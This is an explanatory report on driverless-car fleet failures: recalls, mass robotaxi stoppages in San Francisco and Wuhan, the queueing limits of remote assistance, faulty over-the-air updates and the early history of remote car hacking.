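Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, recalled its whole fleet of 950 cars in November 2023. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and then stopped. Every Cruise car had a safety feature that could make it pull over after a crash. The software misclassified this crash as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

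Cruise corrected the software, but its robotaxi business did not survive. California had suspended its driverless permits in October, and the California State Assembly still lists it as the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. Part of the trouble was that Cruise had withheld information from regulators. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty because its early crash reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging. Regulators rely on companies for most of what they know about these defects, so how much a recall reveals depends on how candid the company is.

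Tesla's recall of December 2023 covered about two million cars, roughly 450 times as many as Waymo's in November 2026. It concerned Autosteer, a driver-assistance feature that keeps a car in its lane. The defect was that its safeguards might not stop drivers from misusing it, for example by not watching the road. Tesla sent out an update with more alerts and stricter checks on the driver's attention.

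Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that remedy was adequate, because cars with the update had crashed. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. NHTSA later investigated Tesla's self-driving software after 58 incident reports, according to BGR.

Tesla had less control over the outcome than Waymo did, because customers own its cars and its remedy depended on changing how drivers behave. Both companies could update the software on every car, but in both cases NHTSA later questioned whether the update had solved the problem.

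### Is the repair loop good enough?

Read favourably, this record shows a fast and fairly open repair process. Waymo fixed the pole defect on every car in 16 days, whereas in an ordinary recall many owners never bring their cars in. None of Waymo's first four recalls involved a reported injury, and anyone can read the filings. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and no update can correct them all. The Los Angeles Times found a falling crash rate, which is also what one would expect if most repairs work.

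On a less favourable reading, a fleet repeats a mistake until somebody notices, and the repair may then fail on every car as well. If N cars each meet the trigger and repeat the mistake r times a day, and the repair takes T days, the expected number of repeats is NrT. Waymo's school-bus defect led to 12 known citations across about 3,000 cars in the 56 days from the first event to the completed fix. A fleet of 20,000 with the same defect and repair time would receive about 78. To keep the number at 12, Waymo would have to find the cause, write a fix and install it on every car in about nine days. Installing the hotfix alone took 12 days because Waymo released it in stages, and rushing a release to the whole fleet would make a bad repair more dangerous.

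NHTSA's recall form has a field for the cause of the defect, but in all six filings from February 2024 to June 2026 it is blank or marked "not reported". The school-bus filing gives the cause elsewhere on the form, but most of the others contain little about why the software went wrong, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a remedy fixes the cause or only the known examples.

The better reading seems to depend on the defect. Waymo has filed no further recall for errors involving towed vehicles or poles, and in those cases engineers could reconstruct a specific situation and test a fix against it. Encounters with school buses and freeway closures take many forms, and incidents of both kinds continued after the repair. Eight recalls are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that updates are least reliable for the mistakes a fleet has the most chances to repeat.

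The recalls are weaker evidence about fleet-wide failure, because in all eight the problem arose in only one or a few cars at a time. If it were triggered in every car in the same hour, even limits imposed the same day would come too late.

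## What happens when many driverless cars stop at once?

Large numbers of driverless cars have stopped together at least three times since December 2025: during a San Francisco blackout, in the Chinese city of Wuhan, and in San Francisco again on the Fourth of July. Each time, the cars caused trouble mainly by standing still, so these events test whether stopping, the usual fallback for a single car, is still safe when many cars do it at once.

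### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo told California's utilities commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote agent to confirm that it can go, and it stays where it is until someone answers. Three days after the blackout, Waymo wrote in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that it had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was young and that they had worked in smaller outages.

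According to Waymo, they also worked for the first five hours of this one. At about 3 PM Waymo began calling some cars back, but only because its own facilities were losing power. At about 5 PM requests rose far above normal, answers slowed down, and some cars sat at dark intersections on already jammed streets. Mass Transit (2026) reports that at 5:46 PM Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. About nine minutes later, Waymo suspended its ride service, told its cars to park and brought them back to its depots in waves. Service resumed the next day in most areas.

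But the city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, testified that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. Her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times to report stuck cars, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that Waymo at first refused to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later it disclosed 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area. The commission defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis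 is probably the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area, an average of about two stops per car.

Waymo attached several caveats to its count, all of which would make the true problem smaller than the count suggests. Some stops had nothing to do with dark traffic lights, such as when a car was stuck behind another stationary vehicle or at a congested merge. Waymo also says that it can't be sure a car needed help unless an expert reviews the stop, and that some of the cars it retrieved were parked out of the way of traffic.

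However, the count leaves out how long each stop lasted, so a car that blocked a lane for an hour counts the same as one that waited for two minutes. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. It also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, although it had published both numbers on its blog two weeks earlier.

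According to SFCTA, at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. First responders had to move at least two cars themselves.

Besides its new way of marking a region as without power, Waymo has set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so that it can react sooner. It told the supervisors that it had given its hotline staff more training and created a system for prioritizing problems, but it did not say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

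Elon Musk posted that Tesla's robotaxis were "unaffected" by the outage (Fortune, 2025). The comparison with Waymo is weak because the commission, in its questions to Waymo, described Tesla's service as having drivers.

### How a surge of requests becomes a queue

Waymo has not published how many requests arrived or how quickly its staff answered them, so the rates in this example are illustrative. Suppose staff can clear 30 requests a minute, which is the rate if all of Waymo's 70 or so remote agents worked on San Francisco and each took 2 minutes and 20 seconds per request. If 40 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 10 minutes.

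In the table, the surge ends after 30 minutes and the rate drops to 20 requests a minute.

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests per minute | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | none |
| 15 | 40 | 150 | 5 minutes |
| 30 | 40, falling to 20 | 300 | 10 minutes |
| 45 | 20 | 150 | 5 minutes |
| 60 | 20 | 0 | none |

A half-hour surge therefore causes an hour of delays. About 1,440 requests would wait two minutes or more. This is close to Waymo's count of 1,593, but only by coincidence.

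A real queue would be messier. A waiting car can't send another request from the next intersection, which slows the growth of the queue, but it may also block other cars. Bryant Walker Smith, a Stanford-affiliated legal scholar, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that pictures of the blackout show some robotaxis blocking others. He suspects that developers lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and that this could cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone. For instance, agents who answer requests in the order they arrive might clear a car to go while the car in front of it is still waiting.

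Call centres plan their staffing with a standard formula called Erlang C, which gives the probability that a caller has to wait. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies it to remote operators. If N is the number of staff and A is the number of requests per minute divided by the number that one person can answer per minute, then:

P(wait) = X / (S + X), where X = AᴺN / [N!(N − A)] and S is the sum of Aᵏ/k! for k from 0 to N − 1.

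With 70 agents who take 2 minutes and 20 seconds per request on average, only about one request in 1,000 has to wait when 20 arrive per minute. At 28 per minute, nearly half have to wait, but only for about half a minute on average. At 40 per minute, A is larger than N, so the formula no longer applies and the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts. A remote assistance centre can therefore seem to have plenty of staff until shortly before it is overwhelmed, which fits Waymo's account of five quiet hours followed by a sudden backlog. A modest cut in requests could also prevent most of the delay. In this example, the rate would fall from 40 to 28 if cars handled on their own 30% of the dark intersections they would otherwise ask about.

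Erlang C also assumes that requests arrive independently, as they roughly do on a normal day. In a blackout, hundreds of cars need help for the same reason. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw and Hampshire, 2019) treats staffing a remote support centre for driverless vehicles as a trade-off between the number of agents, the reliability of the support and the safety of the cars.

Goodall estimates that if all driving in the United States were automated, about 19,000 remote operators working in shifts could support the whole country. He assumes that each car needs help once every 397 hours, which is how often Waymo's cars disengaged in California in 2018, and that each request takes five minutes. About 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any moment, so if all of them needed help at once, there would be nearly eight cars for every remote operator in the country.

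More reliable cars could even make this worse. If cars need help less often, a company can employ fewer agents per car and still answer quickly on an ordinary day, but it will have fewer agents available when every car in a city needs help at once.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 PM that cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service were stuck on the roads. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) describes videos of the cars stopped on major roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing while other drivers steered around them. More than 100 of the hundreds of cars that Baidu runs in the city stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) notes that some videos showed other vehicles hitting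 the stopped cars from behind.

One passenger, Lu Guanggu, told Wang's outlet, Jiemian News, that his car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Nobody answered his repeated calls to customer service, and after about half an hour an automated voice in the car said a "network issue" had caused the stop. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing. The car left the main carriageway only after the emergency call system responded. The trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

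Another passenger's car turned a corner and stopped, and its screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes, he pressed the emergency button. An agent answered within seconds and told him it was a network fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese report on the service's later return. He got out and walked away.

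Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, thinks the cars more likely lost communication with the back end than had a fault in their driving software. He argues that so many cars stopping at once suggests a failure in something they all depended on. The passengers' accounts fit this, since both heard about a network problem, and Lu's car could still drive once the emergency system had responded. The reports also concern only Wuhan, although Apollo Go runs in several other Chinese cities. That would be surprising if the cause were a bug in software all its cars use, but less so if a server or network connection for Wuhan had failed.

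The evidence is still thin. The second passenger's screen showed a fault message for the driving system, and his emergency call went through, so at least one link between his car and the company was working. A local network failure also wouldn't explain why the cars stopped in traffic when they could perhaps have driven to the roadside. Later Chinese coverage often treats the theory as fact. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the hundredth day after the stoppage, states that the cars lost contact with the cloud and that this triggered a minimal-risk stop, but names no source.

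Neither Baidu nor the government has published a conclusive explanation. An official in Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April that the findings would be made public. FintecDaily reported on 5 September that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

The effects reached the whole Chinese industry. In April China stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to a Bloomberg report that The Standard carried through Reuters. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start pilot projects or expand to new cities. Two competitors, Pony.ai and WeRide, said their existing services were running normally. Regulators finished a safety review of the industry in late June, and some cities began issuing permits again in July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*. One of the first permits went to Momenta,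 for trials in Shenzhen. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources for both the start and the end of the freeze, and the ministries did not comment.

Apollo Go was off the road in Wuhan for about four months. Residents saw its cars driving again from early July, some with safety drivers, and by 3 August people could book rides in three districts, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily describes a cautious restart on simpler suburban roads. In one district, users could order a car but waited a long time without getting one.

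China may also change what it requires of the cars. According to the commentary, drafters finished a mandatory national standard on 16 June and submitted it for approval. Under the draft, an automated driving system must use its onboard software to respond sensibly when its connection is unstable or remote help fails, and may not simply leave the problem to remote staff. In both San Francisco and Wuhan, cars seem to have stopped because they were waiting for outside input, which this rule would address directly.

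### Flat batteries on the Fourth of July

On 4 July 2026, San Francisco's traffic lights were working, but people and cars filled the streets around the fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge. Mayor Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that Waymos were struggling before the fireworks began, and that by the end they were stopped in travel lanes and had brought traffic to a standstill. The jam trapped city shuttle buses. More than 30 Waymos were stuck in the show's only parking area, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026).

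Then some of the cars ran out of power. A stationary electric car uses little energy, but a robotaxi has to keep its computers and sensors running, and these cars stood for a long time. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo's staff and the local authorities needed several hours to get through the jam and remove them. The number of flat batteries is uncertain. *Waymo robotaxis disabled and towed during San Francisco's July 4 gridlock* (Alvarez, 2026) says that more than a dozen cars seemed to be disabled, but some of these may just have been stuck and still had enough charge.

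Waymo blamed severe congestion, the number of people travelling and unplanned road closures for its cars stalling on July 4. It said some of the cars drove off once the traffic cleared and that crews towed those whose batteries had run out, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

A remote agent can resolve most of the kinds of stops seen in the blackout, but not a flat battery. A tow truck has to reach the car, often through the jam the car is making worse. The cars behind it wait longer, and some may run flat too. The speed of recovery then depends on the number of tow trucks, and an operator that plans for the occasional breakdown will probably have too few. A car could avoid this by leaving the jam while it still has enough charge to reach a depot, but only if it can find a way out.

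### When a stop is the safe choice

For a single car, the case for stopping is strong. When a car can't tell whether an intersection is clear, going ahead might kill someone, while stopping will usually just annoy people. One Waymo customer caught up in the blackout told Fortune that it was "better safe than sorry". An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily similarly said that Apollo Go's stops in Wuhan were probably a deliberate safety response to an unexpected situation.

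Even one stopped car isn't always safe. On a slow street, other drivers have time to see it and go round. Stopping on an elevated ring road without a hard shoulder also keeps the car from driving into anything, but other drivers approach at full speed and may hit it. The passengers in Wuhan had to choose between staying in a car that might be hit and walking through moving traffic. A better fallback would be to drive slowly to the nearest safe place, but that requires a car that can still detect its surroundings and steer, and a road with somewhere safe to stop.

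Emergency vehicles can usually avoid one obstruction, so delays rise faster than the number of blockages. Suppose an ambulance has two equally good routes, each blocked 1% of the time, independently of the other. It is delayed only when both are blocked, which happens once in 10,000 trips. If stopped cars raise the chance of a blockage to 20% per route, it is delayed once in 25 trips. Twenty times as many blockages therefore cause 400 times as many delays. In a real blackout, delays would be even more common, because the stopped cars would be concentrated in the district without power and both routes would tend to be blocked at the same time.

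San Francisco had complained about individual obstructions well before the blackout. In 2023 its fire department logged about 50 written reports of driverless cars interfering with its work, according to the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). Some cars blocked the way to an emergency or the entrance to a fire station, and others drove into the middle of an operation. Police and parking officers often had to direct traffic around them. A city can manage this about once a week, but on the night of the blackout the same officers were already directing traffic at dark intersections.

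An evacuation would probably be worse than the blackout or the fireworks. During the blackout, the city told residents to stay at home, which took some cars off the road. In a wildfire or after an earthquake, it might have to tell everyone in a district to leave, so a blocked lane would do more harm. Residents without cars might also rely on the robotaxis to get out. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency plans that allow for lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and retrieval crews, and large numbers of people who depend on automated vehicles. A federal advisory committee recommended similar planning in late 2024, but the US Department of Transportation has since disbanded the committee.

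Waymo says that the outage and the number of dark traffic lights were the main causes of the gridlock, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. Nobody has published an estimate of how much faster traffic would have moved without the Waymos. It's plausible that 829 cars, few of them stopped at any given moment, made only a small difference to the city's average traffic. But a human driver blocking a fire truck can hear the siren, reverse and mount the kerb if necessary, while the firefighters waiting behind an empty Waymo had to phone a hotline or move the car themselves.

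### What critics demand and how operators respond

Smith has pushed for four years for SAE to set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. He argues that a car that just pauses in a live lane may belong at Level 3. That would be a problem for Waymo, because Level 3 requires someone ready to take over and Waymo's cars have nobody on board to do so. Waymo says it can't tell whether the cars in its 1,593 stops could have gone on without help unless it reviews each stop. Smith's argument is stronger if they couldn't have, since stopping out of excess caution is compatible with Level 4.

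The engineers Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Reuters that companies should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size, in a story that Cyprus Mail (2025) carried. Koopman says regulators would be "derelict" if they did not respond to the blackout by asking for proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and to require backup staff for catastrophic failures.

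The queue is a good reason to base permits on fleet size. In the example, a fleet with a tenth as many cars and the same staff would have sent about 4 requests a minute during the same blackout. Its operator would have seen no backlog and learned nothing about the limit. Waymo acknowledges this when it says it is now refining its confirmation checks to match its current scale. Small trials can show that a car handles a dark traffic light, but only a simulated surge or a real emergency can show how the whole service copes when hundreds of cars need help.

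Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry. San Francisco Mayor Lurie wants companies to prove they are ready for large crowds and changing traffic before they deploy at major events. He generally supports the industry. His city has little power over it because California licenses the cars. Sam Gebler, the head of the city's firefighters' union, said the technology isn't ready. He has seen the first driverless car in a line get confused and the rest "turn into paperweights".

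Waymo told the utilities commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that new rules should address. It pointed to the improvements it had already made and to its round-the-clock incident managers, who can call on more than 100 experts. It also opposed a required response time for customer support, arguing that staffing needs will change as its fleet grows and its cars handle more by themselves. After the Fourth of July, it answered Lurie by citing other large events it had supported, including the football World Cup. California's DMV said after the blackout that it was writing rules to hold remote drivers to high standards of responsiveness.

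Waymo is right that average response time would be a poor standard, because the average can look excellent until requests surge. It would be more useful to require the company to show how many simultaneous requests it can handle and what its cars do beyond that number. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car onto the shoulder, but by February it had used the tool only in training, so it can't have used it in the blackout. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only Waymo's US-based response team could move a stopped vehicle. The company has not said how many of the roughly 70 agents on duty belong to that team.

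The alternative is to make cars request help less often, which is the approach in both Waymo's update and China's draft standard. This shortens the queue more cheaply than hiring staff would, and it still works when the network fails. The drawback is that a car that no longer waits for confirmation will also act on its mistakes, as Waymo's cars did when they drove into closed freeway lanes.

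## Can a software update disable the vehicles it was meant to improve?

Waymo's school-bus defect came from an ordinary software release and went unnoticed for weeks. Tesla, Jeep and Rivian have each released an update that caused problems within a day. All three updates went to privately owned cars with human drivers.

### Three faulty updates

Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla released version 10.3 of its driver-assistance software to customers with early access to new versions. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the update could break communication between two onboard chips when one of them woke from a low-power state, which the cars use, for example, to watch their surroundings while parked. The neural networks that interpret video on the chip that had woken then ran unevenly and could assign a negative speed to nearby vehicles. As a result, some cars gave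 false collision warnings or braked for no reason.

Customers began reporting the problem the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. It put some of the others back on an earlier version or switched off their collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, so some cars lost these safety features for about a day. By evening, engineers could reproduce the fault at will. They tested a fix overnight and sent it out on Monday morning. By 29 October, all but 17 of the 11,704 affected cars had it. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

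Jeep's update was more dangerous because it could cut the drive power without warning while the car was moving. On Friday 10 October 2025, the company offered owners of the Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid, new software for the telematics box, which connects the car to the mobile network. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) explains that the box could then fail to communicate fully with the processor that controls the hybrid drive, and that processor might reset, cutting the power.

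One owner, Stephen Gutowski, told The Stack that he installed the update on Friday night and read about the fault the next morning. He tried the car in his parking lot, and it cut out after about half a mile. Others wrote on forums that their cars had cut out on highways. Jeep cancelled the update on the day of its release, according to a customer representative. *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* (Bell, 2025) reports that Jeep began restoring the old version on Saturday evening.

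The recall covers 24,238 cars. The company's safety office opened its investigation on the Tuesday, the day NHTSA phoned to report more than 200 complaints. The company knew of no accidents or injuries. Restoring the old software version fixed the fault, but *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes* (Hurd, 2025) notes that many owners had already taken their cars to a dealer, often on a tow truck. FCA US told dealers to stop selling the affected cars (*New Safety Recall Advanced Communication*, 2025). The company was still developing a permanent remedy when it wrote to owners on 20 November, according to the recall summary *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update* (2025).

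In November 2023, Rivian sent out the wrong build of a software update. Its engineers had tested the right one for over a month on at least 1,000 vehicles, but someone then selected a different build with the wrong security certificate. Rivian's software chief, Wassym Bensaid, told Electrek that this build had first gone to at least two developers' vehicles, which the bad certificate did not affect. On customers' cars, the installation froze, the central screens went dark and the gauge display lost some information, but the cars could still drive.

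Rivian halted the rollout within 90 minutes, so the update reached only about 3% of customers, according to Green Car Reports. Rivian had a wireless fix ready in 36 hours. The company says the cars kept driving because it had separated safety-critical systems from the rest. Jeep's telematics box was less well separated, and the fault spread from it to the drive system. An engineer might reasonably have thought that an update to the box needed less testing because the box doesn't steer, brake or drive the wheels.

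### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, which makes security software for company computers, sent out a file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, or less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to estimates in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The outage halted flights and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*.

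The file was a set of rules for spotting attacks. One rule required the security software to check 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When it tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why nobody had caught the mismatch. The rules in the company's tests and in its earlier files of this type accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it. The program that checked each file before release was also written as if all 21 would be available.

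CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages, first on its own computers and then to early adopters, but it did not do this with the rule files, which it classed as data. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company trusted the July file partly because four earlier releases had worked. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not fix computers that had already crashed. Technicians had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file, usually by hand. About 99% of the machines were back online by 29 July, ten days after the file's release.

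Vehicle fleets have similar shortcuts for data, such as the map changes Waymo used in response to flooding. Jeep's filing also describes its interim fix as a back-end policy change. The speed of these channels is useful in an emergency, but a wrong map entry or server setting would spread just as fast. Makers therefore have good reason to test and stage such changes as carefully as new code.

Other parts of the CrowdStrike outage apply less well to cars. CrowdStrike's software loads early in start-up, so an affected computer could crash again before it received a correction. Cars commonly use separate computers for the brakes and the screens, so one bad file is less likely to disable everything. A robotaxi operator also has depots and recovery crews for its own cars, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to find and repair machines in thousands of offices. But a failure is more dangerous in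 a car than in an office computer, because the car may lose power in the fast lane.

### What a staged rollout can catch

CrowdStrike now uses staged rollouts for its rule files too, updating a few machines first and waiting at each stage to check for problems. Tesla's early-access group similarly kept the faulty release to fewer than 12,000 cars in 2021. After its mistake, Rivian said it would try updates on ordinary customers' cars before sending them to everyone.

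Staging works well against faults that show up quickly on most machines. CrowdStrike's file would probably have crashed the first few computers in a trial. Rare faults are much harder to catch. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 vehicle-days, and the maker tries the update on 1,000 cars for two days. The trial covers 2,000 vehicle-days, so the chance that it shows nothing is:

(1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e^(−0.2) ≈ 82%

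The maker would need about 30,000 vehicle-days of testing, or a month with the same 1,000 cars, to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

| Fault appears once in | Chance that 1,000 cars show nothing in 2 days | Days needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cases per day among a million cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 vehicle-days | 14% | 3 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 vehicle-days | 82% | 30 | 100 |
| 100,000 vehicle-days | 98% | 300 | 10 |

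A fault that would probably pass the two-day trial could therefore cause 100 incidents a day in a fleet of a million cars. It would cause one every two or three days in a robotaxi fleet of 4,000.

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that someone notices every incident and that the trial cars face the same conditions as the rest of the fleet. A summer trial in Phoenix would reveal little about how the new software handles snow. If a fault appears only during a citywide blackout, a trial without a blackout will miss it no matter how many cars take part. An attacker could likewise design a malicious update to stay inactive until a condition missing from the trial occurs. Even Waymo's school-bus defect was discovered only after most of the fleet had the faulty release.

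A longer trial of a repair also leaves the old defect on all the other cars for longer. Makers will be most tempted to shorten the trial when the repair is urgent, which is also when their engineers have had the least time to test it. Tesla sent out its fix in 2021 after one night of testing.

### When rollback fails

If a faulty update reaches cars, the maker can send the old version back over the air, but only to cars that can switch on and connect to the network. Bell reports that Jeep's rollback required good mobile coverage and that owners were advised to leave their cars on for at least ten minutes. The faulty part also connects the car to the network. If the update had broken that connection too, the rollback could not have reached the cars, and each one would have needed a visit to a dealer or from a mechanic.

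For a while Rivian seemed to face that problem. Electrek's *Rivian software update bricks infotainment system, fix not obvious* warned that a wireless fix might not be possible. Owners' early reports were confusing, and some said their cars were completely dead. Bensaid's team then found that enough of each car's systems still worked to deliver a repair through them.

A car that keeps the old version of its software in a second storage area can go back to it without a connection. In a cautious design, the car also goes back if the new version can't reach the servers. The second copy is most useful when an installation hangs, as it did on the Rivians. It would have helped the Teslas and Jeeps less, since they started normally and failed later. Reverting only one component can also cause problems, because the others may already depend on the new version. A maker can avoid this by updating and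 reverting all of a car's software together.

A ban on installing updates while driving protects against a narrower danger, that an installation will fail while the car is moving. *The Upsides And Downsides Of Over-The-Air Software Updates For Modern Cars* (Clougher, 2026) lists flawed downloads among the drawbacks of wireless updates. UN Regulation No. 156, which applies in the European Union and Japan but not in the United States, requires makers to prevent driving during an update if it could be unsafe. It also requires the car to return to its previous version or a safe state if the update fails or stops partway. Neither rule would have prevented the Jeep failures. Gutowski's car, for one, installed the update successfully while parked and lost power only on a later drive.

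### Do old test miles vouch for new software?

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles come from many releases, but a car on the road today runs only one of them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes a strict view of such records: testing supports a claim about reliability only if it used the same version of the software. The report gives a formula for how much confidence a test provides. If a car fails k times in n miles, the probability that its true failure rate X is no higher than p is:

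Pr(X ≤ p | k, n) = ∫₀ᵖ xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(x) / ∫₀¹ xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(x)

Here F describes the analyst's beliefs about X before the test. If the analyst considered every value of X equally likely and the car never fails during the test, there is a 95% probability that X is below about 3/n.

In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have 0.21 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles. Vehicles running a new software release would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence, from that release's record alone, that it beats this rate. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA cited in 2025, this would take seven weeks. If Waymo issued a new release every month, each would be replaced before reaching that distance. Human drivers in the United States are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles, so the same test for deaths would take about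 300 million miles, or nearly three years. A larger fleet would need less time but would expose more people to the release during the test.

The strict view ignores useful evidence. Most of the software may stay the same between releases, and the same company builds and tests each one. Waymo's crash rate has been falling even as it has kept changing its software, which suggests that its releases are good on average. But that average is weaker evidence about whether the next release has a new flaw. CrowdStrike had released four files successfully before it released a flawed one. Even if engineers could be 99% sure that each release was no worse than the last, there would be an 11% chance that at least one of twelve monthly releases was worse.

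Evidence that one version of a vehicle's software is reliable is harder to apply to the next version when the software is learned. With ordinary code, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects, but retraining a neural network can alter how it responds to any scene, including scenes unrelated to the new examples. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that using data from earlier versions to support a reliability claim is probably infeasible for learned components, because nobody can explain well enough what the models do. It also warns that reliability doesn't always improve from one version to the next, so each version needs some road testing. Statisticians are looking for ways to count an old version's record as partial evidence for a new one, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026)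 cites several attempts.

Developers rely heavily on regression tests, which check whether a new version still handles situations that earlier versions handled correctly. Simulation makes this practical because computers can replay thousands of recorded scenes overnight and vary the speed or position of other road users. Waymo has also simulated how its software would have driven in reconstructed fatal crashes, in work that *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) cites. After a release, the company monitors its cars to see whether they meet the standards it used to approve the release, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

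Regression tests are better at catching old mistakes that return than at finding new ones. CrowdStrike chose 12 automated test cases to represent how customers would use its software, and all 12 allowed any value in the 21st field. Simulation results are also hard to turn into a crash rate, and *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) calls for a firmer basis for such tests. A car that passes 999 of 1,000 simulated scenes might fail on the road once a day or once in ten years, depending on how often it encounters the scene it failed.

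## Can an outsider take control of many cars at a distance?

The faults described so far were accidents, but an outsider might also take control of cars on purpose. They could break in either through a car's wireless connections, such as Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and the mobile network, or through the websites that owners, dealers and staff use to send commands to cars. So far, researchers have gained the most access to braking systems by breaking into cars directly, but have reached the most cars through websites.

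### Breaking into the car itself

A modern car has dozens of small computers that control parts such as the engine, brakes and windows. They exchange messages over an internal network called a controller area network (CAN) bus. On a basic CAN bus, every computer sees every message and can't check who sent it. In 2010 researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego connected to this network in a test car and sent messages of their own. They changed the speedometer display, stopped the engine and interfered with the brakes. Critics replied that anyone with physical access to a car could just as well cut a cable.

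The same groups then tested whether an attacker could take over a car without physical access. In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues (2011) accepted that critics had been right to call the need for such access unrealistic. According to *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015), the team got in through the radio's music player, Bluetooth and the telematics unit, and could then carry out the 2010 attacks from across the country. The researchers did not name the car, which was a Chevrolet. Wired reported in 2015 that millions of General Motors vehicles had the same telematics system, and that the company had taken nearly five years to protect them fully.

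In 2012, security researchers Chris Valasek and Charlie Miller showed that messages on the internal network could also turn a car's steering wheel. They used a Toyota Prius and a Ford Escape, again with physical access. Steering had become a target because newer cars could park themselves or correct their position in a lane, which required the steering computer to accept commands from the network.

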